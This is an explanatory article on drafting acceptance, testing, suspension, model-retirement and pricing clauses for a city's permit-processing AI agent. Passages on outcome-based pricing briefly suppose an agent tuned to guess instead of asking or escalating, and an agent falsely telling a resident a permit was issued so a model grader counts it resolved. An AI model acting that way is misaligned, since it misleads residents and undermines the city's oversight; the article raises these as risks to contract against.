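Because an agent's results vary between runs, Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) suggests acceptance tests that measure statistical performance on an agreed evaluation set, with thresholds for accuracy and speed. Shumaker's *The AI Benchmark* proposes requiring the agent to pass such a test before it goes live.

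Lawyers disagree about what else the vendor should promise. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) borrows service levels from outsourcing contracts, such as processing 99 percent of invoices correctly, with a discount when the vendor misses the target. Bristows' *Contracting for agentic AI and AI procurement* says it is hard to hold an agent to a specification when the same input can produce different outputs, and suggests defining the actions within the agent's intended scope instead. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* tells governments to ask for real-world data instead of benchmarks run in a controlled environment. The city can combine these approaches, because a pass mark measures accuracy, a list of prohibited actions deals with the worst mistakes, and a check on real applications shows whether the invented tasks were realistic.

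They also differ on how easily a contract can divide responsibility for failures. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) would hold the vendor responsible for faults in what it produces, and the customer for its own data, any changes it makes later and the decisions it agreed to review. Mayer Brown starts from the same principle but warns that many failures have causes that neither side fully controls. For example, if the permit agent refuses a resident because the city's address register lacks a new street, the vendor will blame the register and the city will ask why the agent didn't refer the case to a clerk. An acceptance test avoids much of this argument because both sides know what the test records contain.

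### The acceptance schedule

Suppose the city pays $200,000 for setup and $15,000 a month for the service. The following clauses could form the acceptance schedule, though a lawyer would need to fit them to state law and the rest of the contract.

> **1\. The agent.** The vendor delivers the model, instructions, settings and tools listed in Annex A, each with a version number or date. It certifies that it will use this combination for both the test and the live service. The log of each task records which model handled it.

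Because a score applies only to the combination tested, the annex needs a model name that always refers to the same model. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes "chat-latest", a name that OpenAI regularly points at a newer model. A contract that listed this name would not specify a particular model. The vendor will object that it cannot stop a model it rents from changing, so the schedule needs separate terms for changes.

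> 2\. The tasks. After reading the vendor's list of known failures, the city's clerks write 400 tasks based on the published permit rules. Before signing, the vendor receives the rules, the grading instructions, the share of each type of application, 20 sample tasks and a hash of each hidden file. After delivery, the parties divide the 400 tasks by lot into two sets of 200. Each set includes 60 "repeat tasks" chosen from those that involve a payment or a refusal. The city owns all the tasks, and the vendor may not train on them.

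The vendor will dislike staking its payment on tasks it has not seen, but it can price the work from the rules and samples. The city's finance office may object more strongly, because 400 tasks at $150 each cost $60,000, or 30 percent of the set-up price. A city that can't afford this could produce the second set from templates, though it would provide less information.

> 3\. The test. The city pays an independent tester a fixed fee to reset the records and give the agent each task once, and each repeat task twice more. The vendor supplies a test copy of the service with the same model and tools, and changes nothing until the tester finishes.

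The test takes 320 attempts, less than three working days' normal volume, so the vendor can't reasonably claim that it would overload the service. Shumaker recommends testing on the equipment the buyer will use after launch, not on the vendor's systems. But a hosted agent still runs on the vendor's systems after launch, so the city has to rely on the tester's logs and the vendor's certificate.

> 4\. Passing. The agent passes if it gets at least 180 of the 200 tasks right on the first attempt and at least 45 of the 60 repeat tasks right on all three attempts. It fails if it ever charges anyone twice, cancels another resident's permit or discloses another resident's data. If a safeguard in the delivered system blocks such an action, only that task fails.

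An agent with a true success rate of 85 percent has about one chance in forty of reaching the 180-task mark. The second mark, 45 repeat tasks each solved three times in a row, measures consistency. An agent that solves each repeat task 95 percent of the time has an 86 percent chance (0.95³) of solving a given one three times in a row, and about a 99 percent chance of reaching the mark. An agent with a rate of 85 percent on each task has about a 2 percent chance of reaching it.

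The vendor's best objection is to the absolute prohibitions. An agent that does something prohibited once in 1,000 attempts has a 27 percent chance of doing so at least once in 320 attempts, and the vendor would then lose the whole payment. But Shumaker points out that an agent can be unacceptable even if it is reckless only 5 percent of the time. The last sentence of the clause lets the vendor reduce its risk by building a block on second charges into the payment connection, which would also benefit residents.

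> 5\. Grading and appeals. A program checks the records, and two clerks separately check each final message. A second tester regrades 40 tasks chosen at random. The city gives the vendor the log of every failed task. Each side has five working days to challenge a verdict, and the expert named in Annex B has five more to decide, using only the log, the task and the published rules. For every failure the vendor challenges, the expert also reviews one pass chosen at random. The expert removes faulty tasks, and each pass mark stays the same percentage of the remaining tasks, rounded up. If the expert removes more than 20 tasks, the result does not count.

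Shumaker warns that a right to appeal creates more conflict unless the contract also explains how the parties share results, object and submit evidence. A vendor that risked nothing by challenging failures would challenge all of them, and each successful challenge would raise its score. The random review of passes discourages this because a vendor that challenges failures may also lose passes. It loses a pass only if the agent did not earn it, which answers the objection that the review penalizes appeals.

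> 6\. Retest. If the agent fails, the vendor may repair it and take one retest within 30 days, using the second set of tasks. The vendor pays the tester for the retest.

With two attempts, an agent with an 85 percent success rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing at least once. For an agent with a 90 percent rate, the second attempt raises the chance from 56 to about 81 percent. Since the retest uses new tasks, the city can show the vendor exactly what went wrong the first time. The vendor will probably ask for more attempts. The city could agree if the vendor also pays for each new set of tasks, but every extra attempt gives an inadequate agent another chance to pass. If faulty tasks spoiled the first result, the city should pay for the second test and for a new reserve set.

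> 7\. Deadlines. The city starts the test within five working days of delivery and reports the result within 20. If it misses the second deadline, the vendor may send a warning to the permit manager and the city's lawyer. If ten more working days pass without a result, the city has accepted the agent. Otherwise, only a signed certificate counts as acceptance. A side that blames the other for a delay must report it within two working days, show the cause and continue with any work it can still do.

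Without automatic acceptance, an official who had run out of money could delay payment indefinitely by never finishing the test. The city's lawyer may want to delete the automatic acceptance sentence, because the city could end up accepting an untested agent. The warning makes that unlikely unless two people ignore it. The rule on delays binds both sides. It adapts a rule from Mayer Brown, which would excuse a supplier for the customer's failures only if the supplier gives prompt notice, limits the damage where reasonable and shows that the failure caused the problem.

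> 8\. Going live. For four weeks after acceptance, the agent records what it would do but cannot act. Two clerks separately decide 200 applications chosen at random from this period, and the city compares their decisions with the agent's. For the next four weeks, a clerk approves every charge and refusal, and after that the agent acts alone.

Lawyers largely agree on this step. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* calls it shadow mode and recommends continuing it until the agent's performance has been validated. Shumaker adds the middle stage, in which people approve the agent's actions before it gets more freedom. The vendor will object to the wait. An agent delivered on 1 June might not decide permits alone until September, and a city that has promised a July launch will be tempted to skip a stage.

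> 9\. Payment. The city pays $140,000 within 30 days of acceptance. It pays the other $60,000 if the agent gets at least 170 of the 200 real applications right. If the agent falls short, the vendor may repair it and repeat the four weeks once. The monthly fee starts when the agent first acts on live applications.

The Open Contracting Partnership recommends tying payments to both tested functionality and results after launch. The city's second payment instead depends on how the agent handles real applications shortly before launch, when mistakes cannot yet hurt anyone. The pass mark is lower because neither side knows how difficult those applications will be. If the agent is right 90 percent of the time, the vendor will almost certainly receive the $60,000. If it is right 80 percent of the time, the vendor has less than a 5 percent chance. The vendor may argue that an unusual month could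 cost it money, which is a good reason to keep this payment smaller than the first.

> 10\. Failure. If the agent fails the retest, the city may end the contract and recover any deposit. If the agent got 170 to 179 tasks right and met every other condition, the city may instead accept it at a discount of $5,000 for each task below 180.

The discount makes a narrow failure less expensive to settle. If the city wants to keep an agent that passed 179 tasks, falling one task short costs the vendor $5,000 instead of $140,000, and neither side has much reason to fight over it. The vendor might prefer a right to be paid at the reduced price, but the city would then have to buy an agent it considers inadequate. The contract should state whether these remedies replace or add to the ones the law provides, since a court may otherwise have to guess.

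> 11\. Suspension. The city may suspend the agent at any time, and the vendor must stop it within one hour. The monthly fee continues unless the expert finds that a fault in the agent justified the suspension.

Morgan Lewis describes "kill-switch" rights that let a customer suspend an agent immediately, even if the vendor disagrees. Bristows adds that the contract should state how fast the suspension takes effect and what help the supplier must give. Mayer Brown leaves more to negotiation and asks only that the project's governance process identify who may suspend the agent or restore an earlier version. The city needs the right to suspend immediately because an agent that starts charging people twice could do so to dozens more while a committee meets. The vendor fears that a city short of money will suspend a working agent to save the fee, so the fee continues by default during a suspension.

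### Testing again after a change

Once the city has accepted the agent, the vendor will want to keep improving it. Shumaker suggests new tests after a change of model version or model provider, information sources, permissions or significant settings. The twelfth clause could contain this table:

| Change | New test | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Fresh set of 200 tasks, plus the set used for acceptance | Vendor |
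| New instructions, settings or information sources | The set used for acceptance | Vendor, unless the city asked for the change |
| New tool or wider permission, such as issuing refunds | New tasks for that action, plus the set used for acceptance; clerks approve the action for four weeks | Whoever asked for it |
| New permit rule, form or database | The tasks affected, after the clerks revise them | City |
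| Urgent security repair | The set used for acceptance, within ten working days of the repair | Vendor |
| Maintenance that affects nothing the agent receives or does | None; the vendor gives notice | Nobody |

A fresh set of tasks shows whether the new version still passes under the same pass marks and prohibitions. The old tasks are no longer secret, but the tester can still use them to find accidental damage by running both versions on them in the same week.

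The parties need to decide how much worse the new version may do on the old tasks. A rule that no task may get worse would block almost every update, including one that changed nothing. In the Salesforce test, one unchanged system had different outcomes on 30 of 555 tasks from one run to the next. At that rate, about 11 of the city's 200 tasks would differ, and roughly half of those would go from pass to fail. The city could instead reject a version that passes at least seven fewer tasks than the old one. That rule would wrongly reject an equally good version about 3 percent of the time and would catch a drop of five percentage points about 80 percent of the time.

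#### Why vendors resist fixed versions

Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A company that sells one permit agent to 50 cities has the same problem. If each city stays on its own accepted version, the company has to install and test every security fix up to 50 times.

Fixed versions also slow improvements. The customer-service company Zendesk can evaluate, test and deploy a new model in less than 24 hours, according to OpenAI, whereas the city's test takes weeks. Lawyers disagree about this. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) recommends that service levels cover how long the vendor supports each model version. Mayer Brown wants governance that can adapt as tools change instead of locking in the design used at signing. Shumaker's compromise is to allow updates only if the agent still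 meets the agreed thresholds.

The city can make that compromise cheaper by limiting ordinary updates to two a year. If the tester charges $5,000 per update and checking a fresh set costs $2,500, two updates cost $15,000 a year, about 8 percent of the annual fee. Monthly updates would cost $90,000 a year, half the fee.

#### When the model's owner retires it

The permit vendor cannot promise to keep a rented model for longer than its owner does. Owners' notice periods vary:

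| Company | Usual terms |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models |
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews |
| Microsoft, for models it hosts | A retirement date 18 months after launch, with shorter notice in an emergency |

The notice can be shorter than a buyer expects. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its terms allow faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but it is unclear whether either applied. At least one user complained on the OpenAI Developer Community forum about a shutdown "without required notice". Microsoft sets the retirement date at launch, which makes planning easier, but a customer that adopts a model a year after launch has only about six months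 before it is retired.

Before it signs, the city should therefore ask for the earliest date on which the model could be retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 28 May 2027 as that date for Claude Opus 4.8, so an agent built on that model for delivery on 1 June 2027 could lose it before the test began. A model that remains available may still lose a setting. Anthropic's newest programming interface rejects requests that set the "temperature", a control over randomness, so the city should not assume that every setting in the contract's annex will last.

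> 13\. Old versions. The vendor forwards any retirement notice within three working days and delivers a replacement at least 40 days before the old model ends. It keeps the old version available for 30 days after the new one goes live, unless the model's owner withdraws it sooner. If the old model ends before a replacement passes, a clerk approves every action and the monthly fee is halved until one passes.

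Anthropic's latest model retirement shows how tight this schedule is. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic gave notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. Under the clause, the vendor would have to deliver a replacement by 13 December. If the city tested it in 15 days, 25 days would remain for repairs and a second attempt.

The vendor will object to losing half its fee over another company's decision, but it chose the model and can plan for a shutdown by testing a second one. It could also use a model with downloadable weights, which it could run indefinitely, or ask about dedicated capacity, which OpenAI sometimes offers after a shutdown. If the city insisted on a particular model, the city should bear the cost.

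The testing tools can also be discontinued. OpenAI gave about six months' notice that it would close its evaluation service, Evals, on 30 November 2026. The city should therefore keep its tasks, answer key and grading program in files that another tester can run.

### Paying for each completed outcome

The city could avoid a large payment on acceptance by paying for each piece of finished work. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, argues in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that this aligns its interests with its customers' because it earns money only when an agent completes a task. The arrangement also protects the buyer after launch, when an acceptance test is out of date. But the parties still have to define a completed task.

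Intercom, another customer-service company, charges $0.99 for most outcomes delivered by its agent, Fin. The most common outcome is a "resolution". Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a conversation counts as a resolution if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help.

| How the conversation ends | Charge |
|---|---|
| The customer replies, "That helped" | $0.99 |
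| The customer gets an answer and leaves in frustration | $0.99 |
| The customer asks for a person, Fin asks for details and the customer gives up | $0.99, if the buyer has switched on the setting that collects information |
| Fin hands the case to a person because a procedure written by the buyer tells it to | $0.99 |
| Fin detects frustration and hands the case to a person | None |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | None |
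| The customer later returns to the conversation for more help | Intercom cancels the charge |

A vendor paid on these terms could increase its income without helping more people. It could make the route to a human harder to find, or tune the agent to answer early instead of asking a question, since the vendor earns $0.99 if the customer goes silent after an answer but nothing if they go silent after a question. The Alder Street applicant gives the moving date only if the agent asks, so an agent tuned this way would guess. There is no evidence here that Intercom does this, and its refunds for returning customers make it less profitable, though they don't help with customers who never come back.

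The buyer can also exploit the definition. Intercom bills for a handoff written into a procedure but not for one required by the buyer's general escalation rules. A buyer could move the instruction from the procedure to those rules, receive almost the same service and stop paying for the handoff.

Zendesk uses a stricter definition. It waits 72 hours after the customer's last message, then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent solved the problem. If not, Zendesk doesn't count the conversation against the buyer's allowance. This catches some frustrated customers, but the model judges only the text. If the permit agent told a resident that it had issued a permit when it hadn't, the conversation could still look resolved, and the 72 hours might pass before the resident got a parking fine. Zendesk also controls the model, and its revenue depends on the model's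 judgments.

For permits, the city could pay $6 for each application the agent decides. At 30,000 applications, that comes to $180,000 a year, the same as under the monthly fee. But if the city paid nothing for referrals, the vendor would lose $18,000 a year if its agent sent 10 percent of cases to clerks, and would have a reason to make the agent decide doubtful cases instead. Sierra says it usually doesn't charge for cases it escalates, though it offers blended prices where payment by outcome doesn't fit well.

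The city could reduce this incentive by paying $3 for each necessary referral and charging the vendor for mistakes. Suppose the agent has a 60 percent chance of deciding a doubtful case correctly, and clerks check one decision in 20. If the vendor must pay the city a sum F for each error the clerks find, a guess earns it on average

$6 − 0.4 × 0.05 × F

This falls to the $3 for a referral when F is $150. The clerks find only one error in 20, so F amounts to $7.50 for each error the agent makes, which is less harsh than $150 may look for a $6 decision. Checking that many decisions would take clerks up to 300 hours a year and cost about $15,000.

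Payment by outcome could thus replace the monthly fee, but the city should still run the acceptance test before launch, because sampling finds a double charge only after the agent has taken a resident's money.
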